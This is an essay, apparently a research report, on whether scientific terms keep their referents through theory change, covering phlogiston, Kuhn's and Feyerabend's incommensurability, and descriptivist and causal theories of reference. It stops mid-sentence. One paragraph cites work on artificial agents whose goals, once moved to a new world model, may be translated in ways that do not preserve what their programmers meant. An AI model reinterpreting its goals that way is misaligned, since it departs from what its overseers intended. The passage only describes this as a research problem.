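# Reference Continuity of Scientific Terms Through Theory Change, and Whether the Simplest Mapping Preserves Meaning

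## Old words, new theories and what counts as the simplest mapping

Reference continuity means that a scientific term keeps referring to the same thing after scientists replace the theory in which they used it. Philosophers of science have argued over it since the early 1960s. If chemists in 1780 and chemists now use a word for the same thing, the later ones can say that the earlier ones were mistaken about it. But if the word now refers to something else, it becomes hard to say in what sense the science improved, because the two groups were talking about different things.

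Whether an old term referred to anything does not depend only on whether the statements made with it were true. Eighteenth-century chemists held that flammable bodies contain a substance, phlogiston, which escapes when they burn. A body that loses a substance should get lighter, but some bodies gain mass when they burn, a difficulty that *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (2026) describes. Chemists eventually dropped the word "phlogiston". They kept "atom", although their predecessors had described atoms as indivisible and unalterable, and physicists later split them. Much of what people said about both phlogiston and atoms was false, yet the usual verdict is that "phlogiston" referred to nothing and that "atom" referred to atoms all along.

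The referent of a term is the thing, kind or quantity in the world that the term picks out. A general term such as "metal" also has an extension, which is everything it correctly applies to. Speakers associate a description with a term, which is roughly what they would say if asked what they meant by it.

During theory change, the replacement of one body of concepts and laws by another, a term's description can change while its extension stays the same. Followers of the phlogiston theory took a metal to be a compound of phlogiston and calx, the residue left when the metal is roasted. Lavoisier's party took calx to be the compound, made of metal and oxygen, as *Modeling Changing Scientific Concepts with Complex Networks* (2026) recounts. The two camps disagreed about what a metal is, but they would have classed the same lumps of iron and tin as metals. The extension of "planet", however, did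 change. Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, notes that it excluded the Earth for astronomers before Copernicus and included it once astronomers had accepted his theory.

Norton (2017) argues in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* that whether a largely mistaken description can still pick something out depends on how far apart the candidates are. If coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bagful weighs 51 grams, we infer that the bag holds ten coins, not 10.2, because coins come in whole numbers. Jews, Christians and Muslims describe Jerusalem in ways that cannot all be true, but they all refer to the same city, because no other city nearby fits most of what any of them believes about it. When the candidates are close together, as mathematical functions are, the slightest error in a description picks out a different one. Norton thinks that a person's general attitude to scientific realism, the view that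 successful theories come progressively closer to describing what is really there, determines whether they find it natural to picture the candidates as far apart or close together. It seems at least as useful to check what candidates there are in each case.

A mapping between two theories is a rule that matches terms or states of one theory with their counterparts in the other. "For 'calx' read 'metal oxide'" is a short mapping. With enough such rules, a modern chemist can recover correct predictions from an old textbook. But a rule that works very well for this purpose may still misreport what the old author was talking about, and modern readers are most tempted to adopt the shortest rule.

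An artificial agent faces the same question if its programmers defined its goals in terms of a world model that it may later replace. According to de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, the original goal may not be well defined in the new model, so the agent needs a rule for translating it before it can plan, and the simplest rule need not preserve what the programmers meant.

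### Economy: the rule plus its exceptions

A mapping is more economical the shorter its rule is to state, counting every exception and extra condition. This is a form of what philosophers call syntactic simplicity, the number and conciseness of principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes from parsimony about kinds of entities. The length of a rule doesn't determine how many kinds of entities it introduces.

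An invented case makes the definition easier to handle. Suppose that miners in a remote valley call certain stones "korr". According to their theory, korr soaks up daylight and lets it out again after dark as a glow. Chemists arrive and analyse the miners' store, which holds 800 stones, 300 of them with the label "korr". Every korr turns out to be zinc sulphide with a trace of copper, and the copper accounts for the glow. None of the other 500 stones is zinc sulphide. (Some of them glow too, though they crumble in the hand, so "stone that glows" would not do as a rule.) The chemists consider two mappings:

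- The zinc rule: korr is zinc sulphide.
- The copper rule: korr is zinc sulphide with a trace of copper.

Both rules sort all 800 stones exactly as the miners did. The zinc rule is simpler, since the copper rule adds a condition to it. Then a trader brings a piece of zinc sulphide from across the mountains. It contains no copper and does not glow. It is korr under the zinc rule but not under the copper rule, and the 800 stones fit both answers equally well.

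The result changes if six of the 500 other stones are zinc sulphide without copper, which the miners had tried and thrown aside. The zinc rule gets these six wrong and needs a list of exceptions. Picking one stone out of 800 takes about 10 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), so the list takes nearly 60. Adding the copper condition takes about 7 bits to pick copper out of some 90 elements, and a few more for "with a trace of". The copper rule is therefore longer than the zinc rule alone, but shorter than the zinc rule with its exceptions.

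Statisticians make the same trade under the name of minimum description length. In the simplest version, which *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* sets out, the best hypothesis H for some data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits and L(D|H) is the length of the data once one has the hypothesis to help describe them. For a mapping, H is the rule and D is the record of how the old speakers applied their word, so that the second term pays for the exceptions. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) draws the consequence that matters here: a hypothesis that takes more bits to describe has to earn them back by shortening the description of the data.

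But the length of a rule depends on the language it is written in. If chemists coin the word "korrite" for zinc sulphide with a trace of copper, the copper rule shrinks to "korr is korrite". Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, repeats a more extreme example from the philosopher David Lewis. If we invent a predicate F that means "is such that physical theory T holds", the whole of T shrinks to the single axiom that something is F. The formal theory does not remove this difficulty. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) stresses how much freedom one has in specifying a code, and proves that there are universal codes, whose shortest descriptions agree up to an additive constant. That constant hardly matters for a large body of data, but for one-line rules like those about korr it could easily exceed the whole difference in length between them.

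So ranking candidate rules by simplicity requires a fixed vocabulary. The reasonable choice is the new theory's established vocabulary, used for every candidate and excluding words coined to make one of them shorter. Even then, the ranking is probably unreliable if two rules differ by only a word or two. It is fairly safe when one rule is another with a condition added, or needs a long list of exceptions that its rival avoids.

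### Three questions for each case

With economy defined, one can put the same three questions to any episode of theory change:

1. Which mappings from the old term to the new theory were available?
2. Which of them is the most economical within the old theory's domain of success, the range of circumstances in which its predictions were correct?
3. What does independent evidence show about what the speakers meant?

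The second question is restricted to the old theory's domain of success because the theory made false predictions outside it, and a mapping that had to preserve those predictions would have to preserve the errors too. Norton likewise compares theories only where both might apply. Rivat, in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, goes further and makes the restricted domain part of the standard for successful reference in physics. The test is whether the putative referent can be specified within the range of parameters over which the theory is empirically accurate. But the restriction also makes it harder to choose between mappings. The zinc rule and the copper rule, for example, never disagree inside the valley, and the trader's stone comes from outside it. The narrower the domain, the more mappings will fit it, and the more the choice among them depends on length or some other sort of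 evidence.

Choosing the shortest mapping preserves meaning in a given case if that mapping matches the independent evidence, but not if the evidence favours a longer one. If the evidence does not distinguish between the candidates, the case should not count as a success for the shortest mapping.

### Four kinds of evidence about meaning

The most obvious place to look is the samples speakers pointed to when they introduced or taught the word. Kitcher says chemists originally fixed the reference of "acid" this way, by attaching the label to certain standard substances. But any sample belongs to many kinds at once. Somebody who points at a tiger and coins the word "tiger" has also pointed at a carnivore, a mammal and a vertebrate. The things to which the speaker would not apply the word narrow the choice, so rejected samples matter as much as accepted ones. In the original korr story, the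 chemists are stuck because none of the 500 rejected stones distinguishes between the two rules.

Speakers also gave descriptions, which are evidence of what a term refers to even when they are wrong, but they do not settle the question. In Kitcher's example, a person who believes that tigers are spotted, plant-eating dogs may still use "tiger" to refer to tigers by relying on people who know better. If every statement of a theory helped to fix the reference of each of its terms, all the terms of a false theory would fail to refer, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) explains. "Atom" would then fail to refer, just as "phlogiston" does. Some descriptions must therefore count for more than others, though speakers seldom marked which. In *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996), Papineau accepts that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise in this way, but argues that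 the imprecision does not normally leave the referent undetermined.

Better evidence comes from corrections, the changes of usage that speakers accepted or would have accepted. Kitcher imagines two scientists talking to themselves. One means to name a natural kind (a grouping that exists in nature, whatever people's purposes in classifying), hopes that a certain description fits one, and will abandon the description if it does not. The other means whatever satisfies the description, and will keep to it even if no natural kind does. They may utter the same sentences about the same samples for years, and the difference shows only when the description turns out not to fit the kind. A record of how speakers responded at such a moment is valuable, but often none exists, and historians must then infer what the speakers would have said, which is much less secure.

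The last consideration is practice, meaning what people needed the word for. *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change* (2005) discusses "homology", the biologists' term for the sameness of a body part across species. It argues that neither causal links to samples nor descriptions satisfactorily explain what the term refers to, and that one must also look at how scientists use the concept and what they want to find out with it. If the miners hang korr in their tunnels to see by, they would presumably refuse the name to the trader's dull stone, which is useless to them. If they smelt korr for its zinc and treat the glow as a handy sign of where to dig, they would presumably accept the stone as korr. The 800 stones and their labels could be the same in both cases, but where the miners use korr for light, the zinc rule gets the meaning wrong even though it is shorter.

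These kinds of evidence can conflict, and they have no fixed order of precedence. Kitcher proposes that the correct hypothesis about what a speaker referred to is the one that best explains why he said what he did, given his intentions and surroundings. The answer may differ from one occasion to the next, even when the same speaker uses the same word.

There may also be no answer. Kendrick (2023), in *The Dynamics of Open Texture*, calls a predicate open-textured if there is some object for which no facts, about usage or anything else, settle whether the predicate applies. For example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates. Similarly, if the miners used *korr* for both light and zinc and had never seen a piece without the glow, there may be no fact about whether the word applies to the trader's stone.

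### How the test could become circular

All this assumes that we can find out what speakers meant without first asking which interpretation is simplest, but that is impossible according to a well-known theory of meaning.

Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, presents a puzzle about swapped referents. Suppose "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "Taj Mahal" refers to Billy, and every predicate is adjusted to compensate, so that if Billy runs, "runs" applies to the Taj Mahal instead of to him. Every sentence that was true before is still true. So if an interpretation only has to make the right sentences true, the absurd one does as well as the sensible one. Lewis's remedy was to require simplicity as well as fit. He measured simplicity by the length of the definitions an interpretation needs when they are written in terms of the fundamental properties of physics, and the swapped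 interpretation needs longer ones. On his account, for a word to have a certain meaning just is for the best interpretation, judged by fit and simplicity together, to assign it that meaning.

Williams points out that this view suits Lewis's purposes because it explains why the theorist's methods should lead to the truth about meaning, which is just whatever those methods would ideally deliver. But the view would undermine the three questions. If the usage to fit consists of the 800 stones, both rules fit it, the shorter definition wins, and korr *was* zinc sulphide, regardless of the lamps. The third question would then have the same answer as the second, and economy could never fail to preserve meaning.

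Lewis counted length starting from the terms of physics, whereas economy as defined above counts it in the vocabulary of whatever theory came next. The two measures could disagree, but often they will not, because an added condition makes a rule longer on either count.

A better reason to resist is that simplicity can lead to the wrong referent. Williams argues that if the world is complex enough and a language simple enough, Lewis's account will give words definite but wrong referents. To recognise that result as wrong, we need some grasp of meaning that does not come from the simplicity ranking. Chalmers finds the idea that especially natural properties attract reference interesting, but sees little reason to believe the radical version, on which factors in the world fix what people mean largely independently of their minds.

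Historians need simplicity to some extent. No sensible historian would suppose that past speakers used "green" to mean grue, the philosophers' invented property of being green up to some date and blue afterwards. But a simple explanation of why people talked as they did may not give the shortest rule for translating them. In the valley of lamps, "they wanted light" is a very simple explanation of the miners' behaviour, yet it leads to the longer rule. So the evidence about meaning has to come from samples, descriptions, corrections and practice, not from the length of the mapping. Sometimes that evidence is evenly balanced. Williams, following Hartry Field, thinks this was true of "mass" before the twentieth century, when the evidence equally supported two quantities that relativity theory distinguishes. Choosing the tidier of the two would add nothing to our knowledge of Newton.

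## Incommensurability and whether old terms can be mapped at all

Comparing mappings by length makes sense only if an old term has some counterpart in the new theory. In 1962 Thomas Kuhn, a historian of physics, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend each argued that central terms of a replaced theory often have none. They called such pairs of theories incommensurable. The word comes from Greek geometry and means "without a common measure", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. For example, no unit goes a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, though one can still see which is longer. Kuhn writes in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that both men came to the idea through trouble interpreting scientific texts and concluded that one could not define all the terms of one theory in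 the vocabulary of the other.

### The argument from inconsistent principles

Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, was arguing against the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Nagel held that a later theory absorbs an earlier one when the earlier laws follow from the later ones by deduction, with no change in what the words mean. Feyerabend's objection has four steps:

1. The meaning of an old term depends partly on principles of the old theory, which its users may never have written down.
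2. Some of these principles contradict the new theory.
3. Whoever accepts the new theory must therefore give those principles up.
4. Giving them up removes the old meaning, even if the word survives.

One of his main examples is temperature. Classical thermodynamics deals with heat without mentioning molecules. Its definition of temperature uses an ideal engine that runs between a hot body and a cold one and would run equally well in reverse. If the engine takes in heat Q′ at the hot end and gives out heat Q″ at the cold end, the ratio of the two temperatures is

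T′ : T″ = Q′ : Q″.

Physicists who used this definition also assumed that the ratio is the same whatever substance the engine works with. Feyerabend says, without giving the proof, that the definition and the assumption together entail the strict second law of thermodynamics, under which heat never flows by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. But in the kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, small amounts of heat sometimes do. So no quantity in the kinetic theory has all the properties that temperature had in thermodynamics.

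Nagel thought the two theories could be linked by the hypothesis that whatever has a given temperature in the old sense also has a given mean molecular energy. Feyerabend replied that this hypothesis would be false, because nothing in nature meets the conditions for having a temperature in the old sense.

He did not regard this as a loss, because he thought a break with established usage was usually a sign of progress. He held that scientists should adopt the vocabulary of the best theory wherever it applies, and he ruled out only using both concepts in the same argument. Someone who knows nothing about molecules can go on saying that the milk is at 10 degrees, but someone who believes in molecules cannot consistently mean the same thing by those words.

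Kuhn's example in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, which Norton quotes, is the more familiar word "earth". Some of Copernicus's contemporaries called him mad for saying that the earth moved. Kuhn wrote that they were not simply mistaken, because fixed position was part of what they meant by "earth". To them, a moving earth was something like a married bachelor. Copernicus had to change the meanings of both "earth" and "motion" before his claim made sense.

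The first step is the doubtful one. Most people before Copernicus believed the earth stood still, but it takes a further argument to show that this belief was part of the meaning of "earth", so that the word could not refer to anything that moved. Feyerabend himself allowed that small changes of theory leave meanings unchanged, just as rubber bands of different strengths do not require different concepts of a rubber band. Norton doubts that Feyerabend can make this exception, given how completely he makes meaning depend on theory. Some principles must matter to meaning more than others, and the argument provides no way of telling which. The kinds of evidence described earlier are more useful here. For example, Copernicus's opponents, if asked which thing they meant by "earth", would presumably have pointed at the ground.

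It also doesn't follow from the fourth step that the old term referred to nothing. Feyerabend drew that conclusion about impetus, which physicists before Newton thought kept a moving body going. Their concept of it depended on the law that a constant force produces a constant velocity, and according to Newton's theory no force obeys that law. But Feyerabend's conclusion follows only if a referent must obey the old laws exactly. By that standard, "earth", as Kuhn describes its use, had no referent either.

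### Kuhn's later claim about clusters of terms

In his later work, Kuhn described incommensurability as local, affecting clusters of terms, mostly names of kinds, that people learn together and understand through one another. The rest of the vocabulary carries over, so the two sides share enough language to discuss their differences. McDowell (2025), in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, collects the relevant passages, including one in which Kuhn says he had meant the local version from the start.

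In Kuhn's view, a cluster of old terms is hard to import into a modern theory because kind terms carry expectations about how members of the kind behave. If we added an old kind term to modern chemistry, and the old kind partly overlapped a modern one, anything in the overlap would fall under two conflicting sets of laws. Kuhn called the ban on such additions the no-overlap principle.

Kuhn says that for chemists in 1750, water was an element and being liquid was essential to it, whereas H₂O can also be ice or steam. Chemists did not treat solid, liquid and gas as physical states of the same chemical substance until the 1780s. By contrast, people kept applying "gold" to the same samples, which modern chemists can pick out by a single property, atomic number 79.

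Kuhn does not rank mappings by length, but it is easy to do so. The shortest rule, "For 'water' read 'H₂O'", gets the extension wrong if he is right about usage in 1750. "For 'water' read 'liquid H₂O'" adds one condition and does better. But even the longer rule matches only the samples. It does not restore water's place among the elements or what chemists inferred from that place.

For this reason Kuhn distinguished translating a language from interpreting it. He understood translation as a nearly mechanical procedure that follows a manual. The manual lists which expressions of one language may replace which expressions of the other, allowing for context, without turning truths into falsehoods. The second language must already exist and must not change in the process. Historians interpret when they learn the old language itself, and Kuhn thought they could always succeed in principle. A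 historian who has done so is bilingual and can reason as an eighteenth-century chemist or as a modern one, but she cannot merge the two vocabularies into one usable for research.

Kuhn's manual is very close to what this report calls a mapping, so his claim bears directly on whether mappings exist. But his standard for the manual was stricter, because he denied that keeping the referents the same is enough for translation. This was also the point of his dispute with Kitcher over phlogiston. So a mapping that preserves every referent could exist even where Kuhn was right that translation is impossible.

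Most commentators have taken Kuhn to be a descriptivist, who holds that a term refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. If so, he ought to have been refuted by the causal theory of reference, which holds that a term refers to whatever it has the right causal link to. McDowell points out that Kuhn called the causal theory a great advance. Kuhn thought it worked well for "gold", and for following individual bodies such as Venus and Jupiter through the Copernican revolution, but not for the kind *planet*. On McDowell's reading, Kuhn located the meaning of a kind term in how people sort things into neighbouring groups as they solve problems, rather than in a description they grasp beforehand. Kuukkanen (2010), in *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference*, agrees that people sort things by similarity and difference, but argues that Kuhn still needed descriptions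 to keep the boundaries between kinds sharp.

McDowell's reading fits Kuhn's late writings well. It fits the remark about the earth less well, since there Kuhn does treat a belief as part of a word's meaning. In a paper McDowell quotes, Howard Sankey says Kuhn may have originally intended the local thesis but did not convey it.

### Comparing theories without translating them

According to Kuukkanen, Israel Scheffler was the first to suggest, in 1967, that reference might solve the problem. Scheffler used Gottlob Frege's distinction between a term's sense, which is roughly the way it presents its referent, and the referent itself. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense, but both refer to Venus. Likewise, the sense of "earth" may have changed with Copernicus while the referent stayed the same. If so, Copernicus and his opponents really did disagree, because they made opposite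 claims about whether the same body moves.

Scheffler was also reacting to Kuhn's more dramatic statements, such as that Lavoisier worked in a different world after discovering oxygen. Hoyningen-Huene (2022) recounts in *Is Kuhn's "World Change Through Revolutions" Comprehensible?* that Scheffler called the resulting picture "an extravagant idealism". Hoyningen-Huene thinks Kuhn could have avoided a lot of trouble by talking only about changes of world view.

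Scheffler's distinction between sense and reference allows a term to keep its referent when its sense changes, but it does not show that any particular term did. If a term's sense determines its referent, a new sense may well refer to something different.

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacked the idea of untranslatability. He observed that Kuhn brilliantly describes what things were like before a revolution, but does so in the language we speak after it. If our language could not express the old concepts, Kuhn could not have stated the examples meant to prove that they are untranslatable.

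Davidson argues that we can make no sense of a wholly untranslatable language. Such a language would have to be largely true and yet have no counterpart in ours, but our grasp of truth for a foreign language depends on translating it. For example, we understand what it is for "Schnee ist weiss" to be true by knowing that it is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson thinks partial failures of translation do make sense, but only because most of the surrounding language translates well enough for us to notice them.

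Even then, he says, nothing forces us to attribute the difference to concepts rather than beliefs. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place on each.) He may have misjudged the position of the smaller mast, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from us. Davidson's general policy is charity, which means assuming that other people are right about most things, because otherwise we could not begin to interpret them.

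Kuhn's distinction lets him answer the first point. Writing about old chemistry in modern English may show only that he learned the old language and taught some of it to his readers. The second point is a bigger threat to any inquiry into what past speakers meant, but Davidson's own example weakens it. Davidson says that if the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more plausible that he uses the word differently. So evidence can favour one reading without ruling out the other.

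Sankey, in *Translation Failure Between Theories*, accepts that translation fails but denies that this prevents comparison. He avoids Davidson's objection by treating the language of a theory as a special vocabulary within a natural language such as English. One such vocabulary may be unable to express what another does, but we can describe the failure in English, which contains both.

On Sankey's account, two expressions are translations of each other only if their reference is determined in the same set of ways. So an old term cannot be translated if the new theory has no expression whose reference could be determined in the same set of ways. This can happen because the new theory excludes the kind of thing or the causal process mentioned in the description that determined the old term's reference. It can also happen because speakers of the old theory used several ways to pick out what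 they took to be one thing, and the new theory implies that these ways pick out different things.

Comparison is much less demanding, since it requires only that the terms share referents. In Feyerabend's case, a physicist who accepts the kinetic theory cannot introduce a term for a quantity that strictly obeys the old second law, because she denies that such a quantity exists. She can still agree with a thermodynamicist of the 1850s that one boiler was hotter than another, if both are talking about the same quantity.

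### How far apart the candidates are

According to Norton, whether they are talking about the same quantity depends on which other quantities they might have meant. He calls a space of possible referents dense if every candidate has others arbitrarily close to it, and sparse if there are gaps between them. His bag of 5-gram coins is a sparse case, so a reading of 51 grams still indicates ten coins, though a reading of 56 grams would indicate eleven.

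More generally, if any two candidates are at least a distance *d* apart, a description that misses its target by less than *d*/2 is closer to the target than to any other candidate. For the coins, *d* is 5 grams, so every reading between 47.5 and 52.5 grams corresponds to ten coins. If the bag holds flour instead, there is no smallest gap between possible amounts, so each different reading indicates a different amount.

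Norton's example of a dense space shows why success in a limited domain may not help. The functions y = x and y = sin x both pass through the origin with a slope of 1, and at x = 0.1 they differ by less than 0.0002. Someone who had measured only small values of x, and not very precisely, could not tell which function it was, yet the two diverge widely at larger values of x.

Norton uses sparseness to answer Feyerabend. In statistical physics, the modern form of the kinetic theory, a body at temperature T does not have one fixed energy. The probability that it has energy E is given by

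p(E) ∝ exp(−E/kT),

where k is a constant. Two bodies can come into thermal contact without change just in case they have the same T. For a litre of water the fluctuations in energy amount to less than one part in a trillion. So the old principle is false, as Feyerabend said, but by a minute amount, and Norton sees no other quantity in the neighbourhood that could serve equally well as temperature.

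Norton warns against the common practice of identifying temperature with the mean kinetic energy of molecules, because that definition does not work for heat radiation. In an ordinary gas, though, the two are exactly proportional. A reader who considers only gases therefore has two candidates that fit the old usage of "temperature" equally well, and the one Norton rejects is probably easier to state.

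Norton expects no end to the dispute because he traces the choice between the two pictures to people's attitudes to realism, but his own examples give reason for more optimism. The old city of Jerusalem has a wall around it, so a wave of the hand is enough to name it. But if people divide an empty plain into states and call one Freedonia, a wobble in a line on the map may or may not move the border. One can be a realist about both places. They differ in how the land is laid out, and the things scientific terms refer to can differ in the same way.

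Assigning an old term to its nearest modern counterpart is therefore stable only where the differences between the candidates are large compared with the errors in the old description. "Gold" is fairly safe, because no other metal is similar to it in all the respects that mattered to goldsmiths. "Water" in 1750 is less safe, because H₂O and liquid H₂O are very similar, and they are also the two mappings we have to choose between on grounds of simplicity.

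A stable mapping can also be wrong. If we count coins by weight, for example, we will count ten in a bag that holds only 51 grams of sand. Before we look for the nearest referent of an old term, we need some reason to think that its users were referring to one of the candidates at all.

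## How a scientific term gets its referent

A theory of reference specifies what has to connect a word to a thing for the word to refer to it, so a historian can use the theory as a rule for choosing a mapping. Whatever has the required connection to the old word is its counterpart in the new theory, and if nothing has it, there is no counterpart. Theories of reference differ most when the description that speakers attached to a word turns out to be false, as usually happens when scientists replace a theory.

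### Fitting a description, exactly or nearly

According to descriptivism, a term refers to whatever fits the speakers' description, so a term whose description fits nothing has no referent. Borge (2017), in *¿Soluciona el descriptivismo causal el problema de la referencia de los términos teóricos?*, points out that Dalton's "atom" would then have no referent. Present-day scientific terms may lack referents too, since later scientists will presumably correct today's descriptions.

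Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gives descriptivism a precise form. He separates the words a new theory introduces from the words people already understood, which need not be about observations. The new words get their meanings together, from the roles the theory assigns to the things they name. His plainest example is in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, where a detective reconstructs a crime committed by X, Y and Z. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, the letters name those three people.

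To state this exactly, write the whole theory as one sentence, T[t₁, …, tₙ], where the t's are the new words, and then put variables in their place. A sequence of things realises the theory if it satisfies the resulting formula, T[x₁, …, xₙ]. Lewis defines the first new word as

t₁ = the y₁ such that ∃y₂…yₙ ∀x₁…xₙ (T[x₁, …, xₙ] ↔ x₁ = y₁ & … & xₙ = yₙ).

The theory's first new term, t₁, names the first member of the only sequence that realises the theory. If no sequence realises it, the new terms name nothing. Lewis says they also name nothing if several sequences realise it, because any choice among them would be arbitrary.

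This rule doesn't depend on economy, and Lewis denies that linking an old theory to a new one has to depend on it either. Suppose physiologists posit some hormones and describe each as the substance that certain cells secrete and that controls the speed of certain reactions. Biochemists later find that substances with particular chemical formulas, and only those, fit the descriptions. The biochemistry and the definitions then imply that the hormones are those substances, without any appeal to economy.

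But this works only if the old theory is true, and Lewis admits that more often it is false and only a corrected version survives. For such cases he suggests that the terms name the members of the nearest near-realisation, if it comes near enough. A near-realisation is a sequence that realises a slightly weakened or corrected version of the theory. Phlogiston theory, he says, comes nowhere near having one. He gives no measure of nearness. In *Naming the Colours*, Lewis (1997) acknowledges that things that fill a role imperfectly are "imperfect deservers of the name" but may deserve it well enough, and that no hidden fact settles exactly which of our everyday beliefs about colour are negotiable. He thinks this indecision does no harm within limits. We could give up some casual opinions about colours, but not the belief that there are colours or that we can detect them.

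Lewis also leaves open which version of a theory defines its terms. If the current version does, every small correction changes the meanings slightly, without anyone noticing. If the original version does, the meanings stay fixed, but a historian of physics may know more than a working physicist about what "electron" means. The original version is clearly the better choice for determining what earlier speakers meant.

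### Naming by sample

The causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke developed for proper names in the 1970s, does not require the description to be true. According to Ted Sider's handout *Kripke's theory of reference*, a use of a name refers to an object if and only if a chain of properly linked uses leads from that use back to an initial baptism of the object. Later speakers borrow the reference from earlier ones and may be wrong about almost everything else. But an unbroken chain does not guarantee that the reference stays the same. The handout raises Gareth Evans's example of "Madagascar", which originally named part of the African mainland. Europeans misunderstood the name and passed it on as the name of the island.

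Hilary Putnam extended the theory to kinds of stuff and kinds of thing. *The Meaning of "Meaning"* challenges two traditional assumptions: that knowing what a word means is only a matter of one's psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines its extension, the things it applies to. He argues that nothing could satisfy both, because a word's extension depends partly on what is around the speaker. In a passage reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, he considers someone who points to a glass and says that this liquid is called water. The speaker presupposes that it is the same liquid as most of what other people call water.

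Gold is the standard example. Someone with a lump in front of them says "let's call this sort of yellow metal 'gold'". Hao explains in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that from then on, the word applies to whatever has the same internal structure as the lump. The word "yellow" helped to introduce the term, but gold need not be yellow. deRosset (2011) repeats Kripke's imagined case in which a peculiar atmosphere around the gold mines makes the metal look yellow when it is not. If we found this out, we would say that gold isn't yellow, rather than that there is no gold. So the causal theorist maps the term by collecting the old samples, using the new theory to find what they have in common beneath the surface, and assigning the word to that.

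Under this rule, as Putnam says, "water" had the same extension in 1750 as in 1950. Kuhn thought that in 1750 it applied only to the liquid. Kuukkanen partly sides with Kuhn, saying that the single underlying property Putnam relies on may be necessary for belonging to a kind without being sufficient. Putnam's own wording illustrates the difficulty, because the relation he uses is being the same *liquid*, and it is not obvious whether a block of ice bears that relation to a glass of water.

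Any sample can be named as a member of several kinds, since a tiger, for instance, is also a carnivore and a mammal. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin for "as". Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher tried to solve it while keeping the causal theory, and *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change* states their proposal as a formula. Speakers associate a term with some samples, some foils (things they reject) and a list of typical properties. The term then applies to anything with the inner constitution that helps cause every listed property in every sample and is absent from all the foils.

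In the case of korr, if the miners' list contains only the glow, the relevant constitution includes the copper, because the glow depends on it, and the formula yields the copper rule. If the list also contains the stone's density, the formula yields the zinc rule, because a trace of copper has almost no effect on density and so is no longer among the causes common to every listed property. The samples and the foils are the same in both cases, so only the list changes the result, and the list is a kind of description.

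Even samples, foils and properties together can be insufficient to fix a term's referent. *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change* again uses "homology" as the example. Biologists now have two concepts of homology. In the older one, body parts in different species are homologous if they come from the same part in a common ancestor, as a bat's wing and a human arm do. The newer one, which developmental biologists use, also covers repeated parts within one animal, such as vertebrae. The older concept leaves these out because its purpose was to compare species. A defender of the formula could say that earlier biologists counted pairs of vertebrae as foils, but those biologists didn't bother to label them that way.

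### Why a bare cause is not enough

The other main objection is that the causal theory makes reference too easy. Scientists cannot point at a sample of something unobservable, so they can only name whatever causes certain effects. Since every phenomenon has some cause, the name will always refer to something. In a 1976 passage that Borge quotes, Berent Enç complained that under the theory, we must say that believers in phlogiston were really talking about oxygen. Enç thought it was clear that in discovering oxygen, Lavoisier had also discovered that there is no phlogiston.

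Hao adapts an example from Enç. Smith finds his lettuces destroyed one morning and gives the name "Snowwhite" to whatever destroyed them. The next morning he finds his teacup broken. He has no grounds for saying whether Snowwhite broke it unless he has inferred something about the culprit from evidence such as tooth marks. Hao concludes that without such an inference Smith could not refer to the culprit at all. That seems too strong, because if a rabbit ate the lettuces, "Snowwhite broke the cup" is presumably true or false depending on whether the rabbit broke it, even if Smith cannot find out. Still, a name for a cause about which nothing else is known would be nearly useless in science, because nobody could recognise the same cause in a second experiment.

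Causal descriptivism adds what Smith lacked. The referent must cause the phenomena and must also fit a description of how it causes them. Enç wanted the description to include the properties that make a thing the kind of thing it is. Robert Nola proposed in 1980 that it should mention only a causal power and the circumstances in which that power produces the phenomena. Stathis Psillos has defended both options at different times. His general formula, which both Borge and Hao reproduce, is

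R(x) = x causes the phenomena Φ, and D(x),

where D(x) describes how x is supposed to be causally connected with Φ. A term refers to x if and only if R(x) holds.

Rivat reconstructs Psillos's version of 1999 as three conditions for a term t in a theory T to refer to x:

- **Causal link:** speakers introduce or use t to pick out some cause x of the observed phenomena Φ.
- **Satisfaction:** x satisfies the core description that T associates with t in explaining Φ.
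- **Tracking:** that description captures the properties that make x the kind of thing it is and that T cannot do without in explaining Φ.

The causal link supplies a set of candidates, and the other conditions are supposed to reduce it to one. How well they work depends on how much the description includes. If it includes too much, probably nothing satisfies it, and the account is no better than plain descriptivism. If it includes too little, reference becomes too easy again. Psillos answered that scientists generally take care to attach enough description to a term to identify its referent, but not so much as to rule out continuity. Hao doubts that they are always so careful, and gives the electron as a counterexample.

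In *Causal descriptivism and the reference of theoretical terms* (2012), Psillos dropped the requirement that the description contain kind-making properties and accepted any stable identifying properties that contribute to the causal role. Borge thinks this version demands too little, though he also thinks the earlier one demanded too much. He imagines a world where chairs grow naturally and are held together by fasteners too small to see. Scientists infer that the fasteners are nails and correctly describe all the properties by which nails would hold a chair together, but the fasteners are screws. Their description of the causal role is true of screws, but Borge says their word "nails" does not refer to screws.

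This is less damaging than it looks, because "nail" is an existing word. If the scientists had coined a new word for the fasteners, we would naturally say that they had discovered the fasteners but got their shape wrong.

### Galileo's "heaviness"

Rivat's test case is the word "heaviness" in Galileo's later works. Galileo used it for the cause of the free fall of bodies near the ground, and he described it as an internal quality that all such bodies have. Newton explained the same falls by a force that the Earth exerts on each body. In modern notation, their laws are

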